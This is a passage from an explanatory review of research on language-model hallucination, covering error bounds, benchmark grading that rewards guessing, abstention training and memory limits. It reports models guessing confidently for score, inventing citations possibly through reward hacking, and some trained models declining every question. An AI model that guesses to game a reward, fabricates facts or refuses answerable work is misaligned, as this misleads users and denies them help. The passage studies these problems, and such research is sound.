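whatever q is. Doubling this gives the full probability of meeting a question whose answer is missing from the data, which the singleton rate estimates. The term with √N allows for error in that estimate and for lucky draws.

For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and a δ of zero, the bound is

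- 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.1179 ≈ 0.08 for a million examples
- 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18 for 100 million examples

With fewer than about 330,000 examples it guarantees nothing.

This repairs a weakness in Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem, where the corresponding allowance for birthdays was about 0.165, most of the singleton rate. The new allowance is so small because the theorem assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer and that all candidates are equally likely. But the allowance for sampling rises from about 0.005 to 0.118 for a million examples.

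Kalai and colleagues also describe a model with a δ of zero that comes close to the minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions it abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With probability at least 99%, its error rate is at most

sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

which is about 0.201 for birthdays with 100 million examples. No calibrated model can be below 0.18 in this setting, and at least one is no higher than 0.201.

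This model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If writers decline to give a birthday 10% of the time, a calibrated language model also declines 10% of the time. If it never saw the birthday in training, it guesses the other 90% of the time. It has learned how often writers abstain, which doesn't depend on which birthdays it has seen. A model that abstained on exactly the questions it had never seen answered would make no errors, but it would output "I don't know" far more often than the training text does, so its δ would be about 0.20, enough to remove the guarantee.

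### Errors from poor models

Some models fail at classification even when the training data contain everything they need. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve, using any threshold. The main theorem holds with opt in place of err_iiv. For questions with few possible answers, however, the ratio |V|/|E| is too large for the theorem to be useful, as when one right answer and one wrong one give a ratio of 1.

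Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions that have one correct answer and no option to abstain. If every question has at least C choices,

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

With a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, the classifier accepts each answer with exactly the probability the model gives it. The classifier then rejects correct answers as often as the model errs, which adds err/2 to the misclassification rate. Accepting wrong answers adds at most err/(2(C − 1)). Some threshold must do at least as well as this average, and rearranging gives the bound. The bound has no δ term, so it applies however developers trained the model.

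The paper's example is a trigram model that has to finish two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", with "her mind" or "his mind". The model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it can't tell the sentences apart, and the best possible classifier is wrong half of the time. With two choices, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one half. A direct calculation gives the same figure. If the model writes "her mind" with probability q, it is wrong with probability q on the "He" sentence and 1 − q on the "She" sentence, which averages one half. More data would not help. A model that used more of the preceding words could solve the problem, but the amount of data that models of this kind need grows exponentially with the number of words they use.

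Kalai and colleagues also class letter counting as a poor-model error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but they report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, counts letters reliably. R1 spelled out the word one letter at a time and found one D. This is good evidence that the error doesn't come from a missing fact. Letter counting illustrates the bound less clearly than the trigram does, because nobody has calculated opt for a modern network. A network may be able to represent a rule without having learned it, and opt measures only what the network can represent.

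Classification can also be hard because it would take too much computation. Suppose the question is "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a message encrypted with a secure cipher and the model lacks the key. No efficient classifier can tell the correct decryption from a random message much better than chance. Kalai and colleagues show that if the training text always supplies the answer, a calibrated model that can't break the cipher must give a wrong decryption nearly every time. It would hardly ever say "I don't know", even though that would be a valid response.

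### From base models to assistants

The inequality holds for any language model, whether or not it can reason or search. But the reason to expect a small δ applies only to training on log loss, so the theorem gives a useful lower bound on the error rate mainly for base models. Even for base models, the theorem simplifies how people ask questions.

First, it assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and expect higher error rates when the assumption fails. They give the example of an unusual question, "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which some models may get wrong because the training text usually has a different version. But the error rate could also be lower if users ask mostly about celebrities and capital cities, because they will then ask for fewer missing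 facts than the singleton rate implies.

The arbitrary-facts theorem also assumes one way to write each fact. If the training data contain a question about a person's birthday once in each of two wordings, a count by exact wording finds two singletons, although the fact appears twice. The bound is then too high for any model that treats both wordings as the same question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) provides some evidence that base models do. Varying the wording of questions did little to improve the calibration of Llama 2's base version, which suggests that it was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

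The theorem counts a response as an error if it contains a single falsehood, which raises a different problem for longer answers. Among biographies that make 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, about 64% would count as errors. A reader might reasonably consider most of those fairly accurate.

Some kinds of post-training can increase δ. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the model Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated. The researchers measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, not δ itself, but the result fits the argument because the third version's training no longer rewarded matching the distribution of text.

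Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucinations to zero. Their theorem implies only that such a model would have a large δ. In the birthday example with 100 million examples, a δ of 0.18 is enough to remove the guarantee of hallucinations. Xing, in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, reads the paper as showing that hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable", which is a mistake for assistants.

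A large δ doesn't make an assistant truthful either, because a model can depart from the training distribution by guessing more as easily as by abstaining more. The theorem therefore gives no error rate for ChatGPT or Claude. It also can't explain why three assistants invented meanings for "PGGB" instead of declining to answer. Whether an assistant guesses or declines depends on which answers developers reward after pretraining.

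## 2025: How grading rewards guessing

Post-training reduces hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it would reduce them further if developers measured progress differently. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". To score well on these tests, a model should always guess when it doesn't know the answer, just as a student should on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

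### Why abstaining never pays

Suppose a grader gives some responses to a question 1 point and the rest 0, and gives every abstention 0. A model may be unsure which responses will score, but it knows that at least one will. Let q(r) be the probability, given the model's beliefs, that response r scores a point. Adding up over all the responses that aren't abstentions gives

Σ q(r) ≥ 1

The list of possible responses is finite, so at least one has a probability above zero of being correct. That response has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the responses.

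If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses will on average get 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and so score ten points more than a model that always declines to answer.

The proof assumes that some response other than an abstention is correct. A few tests are designed to break this assumption. BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that there is no way to tell.

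### Ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that were prominent on leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. In SWE-bench, models try to fix problems in real software, and a model that admits it can't find a fix scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also reports how well models estimate their own accuracy, but its main score is the share of correct answers.

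The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than an invented answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent tests reward abstention. But developers often quote scores on these ten, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a specialised hallucination test has little influence if a model loses points on all the other tests for declining to guess.

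On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Ranking the two models by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

The researchers then told both models never to abstain. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, while its error rate rose to 76.7%. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of its extra answers were right. Those guesses reversed the models' accuracy ranking, even though they are almost useless to a user.

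### What a penalty changes

Suppose a wrong answer now costs L points and an abstention still scores 0. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right gains by answering only if

p − (1 − p)L > 0

which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L) = t

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer therefore give confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A grader can create the same incentive for a threshold t by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. For example, 75% credit for abstaining has the same effect as a three-point penalty for a wrong answer. C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970.

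Even a small penalty for wrong answers discourages the guesses least likely to be right. If the question is a stranger's birthday, a penalty of a hundredth of a point is enough to make declining better than guessing. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5-mini would have scored −4.8 points per hundred questions in its original run and o4-mini −56.2, both below the zero they would have scored by declining every question.

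No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator, so they propose open rubrics, which include the penalty in the question. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

### Testing a safeguard under four scoring rules

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this on four frontier models, with and without a stated rule. The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

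| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

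The check reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated, the check improved every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers.

However, the second column of scores shows that the check improves scores under a penalty even when the model isn't told about the penalty. At L = 1, stating the rule raised the scores of all four models without the check, because they abstained more. The improvement in the third column comes from a different procedure. The rule there forbids abstaining, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers. Their proof shows that no rubric could have made abstaining beneficial at a penalty of zero.

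The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but not that they cause models to hallucinate, because the researchers trained no models and didn't study how developers choose between them. In OpenAI's announcement of the first version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues wrote that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They claim that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their scores, so a habit that raises scores tends to persist.

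### Changing the reward

Grading also encourages guessing more directly, because developers often use the same right-or-wrong score as the reward in reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. A common method samples a group of responses to each question, then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. If some responses are right, wrong answers and abstentions both fall below the average, and training suppresses them equally. If none is right, they all score zero and nothing changes, so training never reinforces abstention.

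*KARL* (2026), a study of how to train models to abstain, found that right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy but eliminated abstention and led to high rates of hallucination. This is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of leaderboards, because the researchers trained models and observed the effect of the reward.

Comparing released models is less conclusive. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to 12 open models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. A scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

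One would expect this if developers had rewarded answers that look well sourced. But the models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they didn't know. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise the rate most where the incentive to invent was greatest, and it didn't. He concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question.

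Several groups have run such experiments on factual questions. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave a full point for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

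In these results, a different reward made Qwen3-8B say "I don't know" far more often, mostly when appropriate. This answers an objection in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which argues that a language model can only generate text, so it has no alternative to guessing and rewards affect only the style of its guesses. But "I don't know" is also text, so a model can generate it instead of a guess.

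The same experiment shows that a reward doesn't fully determine a model's behaviour. If an abstention earns as much as a correct answer, the threshold t is 1, and a model should answer only when it is certain. Under this reward, Qwen3-8B still attempted 44.8% of the PopQA questions and got most of those wrong.

Training can also make models abstain too often. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, a model does best by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds one half. But *KARL* reports that models trained this way often ended up declining every question. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores above the group's average. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

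Researchers have tried to avoid this by adjusting the reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, estimates the model's chance p of answering each training question correctly and sets the base reward for declining at 1 − p. If the model has a 20% chance of being right, declining earns 0.8 and answering earns 0.2 on average. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the reward during training by comparing the model's responses to the same question. It beat fixed rewards on only 17 of 31 datasets, but it didn't reduce accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could substantially reduce wrong answers with few drawbacks, especially in larger models.

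Developers can therefore train models to guess less without waiting for leaderboards to change. This weakens the claim that hallucinations persist because of public benchmarks, but supports the underlying claim that rewards affect how often models guess. None of these studies shows how much of the guessing by ChatGPT or Claude comes from the rewards their developers used, which are mostly secret.

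### Whether models can follow a threshold

Open rubrics work only if a model can estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the stated threshold. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero without the consistency check. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested these abilities separately in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so abstention depended on the wording of the prompt and hardly at all on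 the threshold.

Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked them whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models scored 0.037. Larger models may do better, but Moon describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to do so only if its confidence was below 10%.

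Training on stated thresholds doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. Each prompt stated a random threshold, with a matching penalty for errors. The model learned to abstain more, but at about the same rate whatever the threshold, and it declined questions even when errors carried no penalty.

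They had more success when they asked the model to state its confidence p and left the decision to a simple rule, which withholds the answer if p is below the threshold. Averaging the rewards over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

R = 2pv − p²

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

For any given q, this is highest when p = q, so the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately. It can also earn more by raising q, so the reward doesn't discourage it from solving more problems.

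On a hard set of competition problems, the researchers measured how much abstaining improved each model's ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. The logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by factors of about 2.2 and 1.2. This suggests that a model can learn to judge its answers without becoming much better at producing them. It doesn't mean that the small model made fewer mistakes than GPT-5, because each model is compared only with itself.

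Such estimates may not carry over to other questions. Moon also adjusted the model's confidence to match its accuracy on one set of trivia questions, then applied a threshold from outside the model. On a different set, at a threshold of 75%, this method did worse than telling the model that it could reply "I abstain".

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. An assistant has to infer from the context how much an error would matter, and a test that always supplies the threshold doesn't measure that skill. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess…", which are often the most useful.

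### Scores in late 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has deducted one point for each wrong answer since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero at first. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

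Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct. This rate fell from 92% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly always guessed when it lacked the answer, as the incentive argument predicts, although the older GPT-5-mini had declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. Most prominent tests still gave no credit for abstaining when the rate fell, so developers can evidently reduce guessing despite right-or-wrong benchmarks. Outsiders can't tell which change in training caused the drop.

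The newest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, use a revised set of 3,000 questions, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is high, because that 12% is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. But about 87% of the answers it gave were correct, well above the 50% at which guessing breaks even under this rule, so a high hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model guesses recklessly.

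A low rate also doesn't show that a model has learned many facts. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate on the new test, at 4%, but a model with only 1.7 billion parameters comes next, at 8%. In September, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate on the old test, at 1%.

A reported hallucination rate can depend more on the measure used than on the model tested. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, later the same day, as 2%. Artificial Analysis measured a far higher rate, 51%, using a measure that counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly.

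Artificial Analysis now includes abstention in its main ranking of models, much as Kalai and colleagues recommended. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall score, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. If a model is accurate enough, this combination can reward it for withholding a correct answer. For example, a model that answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 9, earns 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucinations, or 10.04 in all. If it had correctly answered one of the questions it declined, its hallucination rate would have risen from 12/21 to 12/20, and its total would have fallen to 10.00.

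## 2026: Limited memory and the errors it favours

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't. In February 2026, Guo and Li showed that limited memory can prevent this even when the training data contain every fact and no errors. They make the closed-world assumption that every other statement is false, so their result does not depend on the missing facts that Kalai and Vempala blame. They presented the paper at the ICML conference.

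### Telling facts from non-facts

The setup is a huge list of plausible statements, of which n, picked at random, are facts. After training, the model gives each statement a confidence score from 0 to 1. Because the facts are arbitrary, it has to rely on what it has stored.

In 1970 Burton Bloom described a compact summary of a list, now called a Bloom filter. A program can use one to check web addresses against a list of dangerous sites. The filter recognises every address on the list, but it also accepts a small share of other addresses. Allowing these errors lets the filter use much less memory than the list.

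A thought experiment gives the least memory such a filter needs. Suppose we generate numbered filters at random, each of which accepts any given statement with probability 1%. The chance that a filter accepts all n facts is 0.01ⁿ, so we would have to try about 100ⁿ filters to find one that does. We can then store that filter as its number, which takes log₂(100ⁿ) bits, or about 6.6 bits per fact. If the filter may accept only 0.1% of non-facts, it needs about 10 bits per fact, and neither figure depends on the number of non-facts.

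Guo and Li's theorem covers models that return any confidence score. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution P departs from another distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero if P and Q are the same and large if outcomes that are common under P are rare under Q. Let P be the distribution of the model's scores on facts and Q the distribution of its scores on non-facts. When facts are a tiny share of all statements, the minimum memory per fact is the smallest KL(P‖Q) possible with both kinds of error within the chosen limits. The filter above accepts every fact and 1% of non-facts, so its divergence is log₂(1/0.01), again about 6.6 bits.

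Forgetting some facts saves memory. If the model rejects a share a of the facts and accepts a share b of the non-facts, the minimum is

(1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/b) + a log₂(a/(1 − b))

bits per fact. With b at 1%, forgetting a tenth of the facts lowers the cost from 6.6 bits to 5.5. Reducing b to zero makes the cost infinite, unless the model rejects everything. In a finite world the cost is only large. Storing 10,000 random 13-digit numbers exactly takes about 31 bits each.

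### Why log loss favours false confidence

Suppose a model has 2 bits of memory per fact and trains on equal numbers of facts and non-facts, labelled as such. It can use those 2 bits to rule out three-quarters of the non-facts without ruling out any facts, and it gives those it rules out a score of zero. It can't distinguish the remaining non-facts from facts. The training statements it hasn't ruled out include four facts for every non-fact, so it minimises log loss by scoring them all 0.8. The model is therefore 80% confident in every fact and in a quarter of all non-facts.

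With the same memory, the model could forget a fifth of the facts and accept only about 10% of the non-facts. But the sum of its average losses on facts and non-facts would rise from 0.63 to 0.83. Log loss is infinite for a fact that scores zero, so the model would have to give every rejected statement a score of about 0.18 in case it is a forgotten fact. That adds a small loss on each of the many non-facts the model rejects.

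Guo and Li prove that the first pattern is the only optimum. With B bits of memory per fact, an ideal model gives every fact the same high score, gives that score to a fraction 2⁻ᴮ of the non-facts too, and gives the rest zero. Putting more weight on facts in training raises the shared score but doesn't separate the facts from the high-scoring non-facts. A confidence threshold can't separate them either, because any cutoff that keeps the facts also keeps those non-facts.

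This conclusion depends on the log loss. By the formula for forgetting, a model with 2 bits per fact could instead recognise only 20% of the facts and accept one non-fact in 12,500. Limited memory forces a choice between forgetting and false confidence, and log loss favours false confidence. A developer who preferred forgetting would have to train the model differently, because thresholding the first model's scores can't change what it stores.

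The theorem also describes a model that learns from labelled non-facts, whereas a base model learns only to predict text. So the theorem applies most directly to a system that judges whether statements are true, and only by analogy to one that writes them.

### Random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training two-layer transformers to recognise 15,145 random 15-letter strings, which served as the facts. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters and made 30,000 passes over the facts, with fresh non-facts each time. Most non-facts scored near zero, but some scored as high as the facts, so the high scores formed a tail rather than the single spike the theorem predicts. The model with one parameter per fact used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the losses it achieved.

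In a variant where facts made up 0.3% of all possible strings, the model stored 1.81 bits per fact, while the minimum needed to achieve its losses was 1.61. At 1.61 bits, an ideal model would give about a third of all non-facts the same score as facts. Quadrupling the weight on facts reduced the amount stored to 1.58 bits per fact, so pushing the model to recall every fact made it more prone to hallucination. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasise rejecting non-facts during training.

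They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. To make false ISBNs look real, they kept a genuine four-digit prefix, randomised the next eight digits and recalculated the check digit. Across 12 runs, the models used 14–22% more information than the minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off, even for real ISBNs. One ISBN run stored about 3.4 bits per fact, and even an ideal model storing that much would accept about 9% of the false numbers.

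These results are good evidence that small networks come close to the predicted optimum when developers train them on exactly this task. But the closed world is artificial. The researchers removed only the 10,000 chosen ISBNs from the set of non-facts, so any other real book's ISBN would have counted as false.

### Distorted facts and missing facts

Many hallucinations are wrong answers to questions, such as a false birthday, rather than false statements that a model accepts. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, published in September, ask how often a model with limited memory must answer wrongly. They assume N possible questions, each with one of K equally likely answers. The model sees the answers to M of them, stores B bits and then has to answer every question. Its error rate is at least

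(M/N) × D(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K)

The second term covers questions whose answers the model never saw, so it has to guess. The first covers answers that it saw but stored imperfectly. D(r) is the lowest possible share of wrong answers when the model stores r bits per answer. Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory gives the number of bits needed for an error rate of D:

r = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

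where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). The model saves h(D) bits by not recording which of its answers are wrong, and D log₂(K − 1) bits by not recording the corrections.

A birthday has 365 possible answers, so storing it exactly takes 8.51 bits. With only 4 bits per birthday, the minimum error rate D is about 41.5%, because 8.51 − 0.98 − 3.53 = 4.00. The model therefore gets at least 41% of the birthdays in its training data wrong. If that data included birthdays for only half of the people it is asked about, its overall error rate is at least 71%.

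A model could also use the same memory to store 47% of the birthdays exactly and none of the others. Its accuracy would fall from 58.5% to about 47%, but it could say "I don't know" whenever it lacked the answer. The ideal imperfect code can't do this, because each of its answers has the same 58.5% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the exact store scores 47 points per 100 questions and the imperfect code scores 17. Right-or-wrong grading favours the imperfect code, so this grading may affect both whether a model guesses and how well it can tell its guesses from its knowledge.

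More training data can reduce a model's overall error rate while making its recall of each fact worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' calculations, a model has 160 bits of memory for 5,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. If it is trained on the answers to 50 questions, it gets 1% of those questions wrong and 89.1% of all 5,000. If it is trained on 2,000 and spreads its memory evenly across them, it gets 79% of those wrong but only 85.5% of all 5,000. A model that stored answers selectively could keep the earlier ones.

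To look for this effect in real models, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to associate random names with random digits from 0 to 9. They varied the number of facts and the LoRA rank, which determines the size of the adapter. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers about names the model had trained on, which would be 90% if it were guessing.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
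| 512 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 10.5 |
| 28,672 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

The pattern fits the theory, but a shortage of memory may not be the cause. Storing 28,672 random digits takes about 95,000 bits. The smallest adapter has roughly three million parameters, so it could hold about 500,000 bits at the 0.17 bits per parameter that Guo and Li measured in their own rank-4 adapters. The model saw each fact only 20 times, in two wordings over ten passes, so it may have had too little training, and larger adapters may learn faster as well as hold more.

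Paraphrasing the questions also increased errors. With 8,192 facts, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 33% of direct questions wrong and 57% of paraphrased ones. In another test, 28,672 questions depended on only 2,868 independent facts, and the error rate fell from 87% to 56%. This structure clearly helped, but much less than the theory allows. With 2,048 unrelated facts the error rate was only 8%, so the model was far from storing each underlying fact once and deriving the rest.

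### Common facts and rules come first

When memory is limited, log loss also affects which facts a model stores. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, treat training as data compression. A bit used to store a common fact reduces the loss every time the fact appears, so an ideal model learns grammar first, then common facts, then rarer ones. If each extra bit halves the loss on a fact, the best allocation gives no bits to facts below some threshold frequency, one bit to a fact twice as common as the threshold, and three bits to a fact eight times as common.

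The threshold falls as the model grows, so a small model can fail on a fact it has seen many times. This could help explain invented references.

Pan and colleagues tested the idea on 400,000 invented profiles, some of which appeared much more often than others. Guo and Li report that the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong, though its sentences were well formed. Guo and Li point out that the models invented details instead of leaving them out, but the training text consisted of complete profiles, so the models had no examples of leaving details out.

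Rules compete with facts for the same memory. In October 2026, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divided the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts: the rules, the arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. This last part is useless for answering questions. Suppose the total is C bits, of which the rules take at least C_rule and the record at least C_gen. If the model recognises all n arbitrary facts and these are a tiny share of the candidates, the share of non-facts that it also accepts is at least

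2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n)

With 10 million bits for a million facts, this minimum is about 0.1%. If rules take up 4 million of those bits, the minimum rises to 1.6%. A model can therefore become better at reasoning and worse at rejecting false birthdays if its total memory stays the same.

Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters. The training data included 24,704 arbitrary facts and others that followed from them by rules. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. When the researchers increased the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 but kept the number of training examples the same, models of a given size generally accepted more false statements, though larger models did better.

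The method of counting errors weakens this evidence. It set the threshold for accepting a statement at the lowest probability the model gave to any true fact, including those that followed from rules. One failure to apply a rule could therefore lower the threshold for every statement, and false statements about arbitrary facts could pass even if the model remembered those facts perfectly. The result may partly reflect poor reasoning instead of lost memory.

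### Whether real models are short of memory

Large models seem to have plenty of room for facts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that well-trained transformers can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and John Morris and colleagues put the figure at about 3.6. At 2 bits, a model with 34 billion parameters could hold the birthdays of all eight billion people alive, not counting the memory needed to identify each person.

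Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers on random facts until they recalled every one. On the six largest datasets, the models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter when all parameters were counted, which is close to the earlier estimate. The number of facts grew exponentially with the width of the network, which is the length of the vector it uses for each token. This looks more optimistic, but the models also needed a table of token vectors with a row for every name. In one model that memorised 49,920 facts, the table contained 99% of the parameters, and only 4,617 were outside it.

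Models need to see a fact many times to reach such figures, whereas a stranger's birthday may appear online once or twice. Basareh and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Basareh and colleagues' own models saw each fact up to 40,000 times. A 2024 study estimated that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters, but it trained for only 50 to 200 passes, and recall was still improving at 1,000.

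*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) divides a real model's parameters into shares for facts, skills such as reasoning, and language. Better training methods can shrink the shares for skills and language, but random facts can't be compressed, so their share has a fixed minimum size. Guo and Li add that training methods that help a model generalise, such as stopping early or keeping parameter values small, also discourage memorisation. They conclude that the memory available for arbitrary facts is far smaller than the parameter count suggests.

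This is plausible, but some of the evidence for it points to too little exposure in training rather than too little memory. Guo and Li cite the 253-million-parameter model from Pan and colleagues' test as an example of a small memory budget. At 2 bits per parameter, that model could hold about 500 million bits. Storing all 400,000 profiles would take only 40 million bits, even at a generous 100 bits each. The model more likely failed on rare people because four appearances were too few to learn from.

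Guo and Li's theorem holds in either case, because it counts the information a model has stored and doesn't depend on why there is so little. Developers would need to add parameters if models lack space, but repeating rare facts in training would help more if models have had too little exposure to them.

### What retrieval changes

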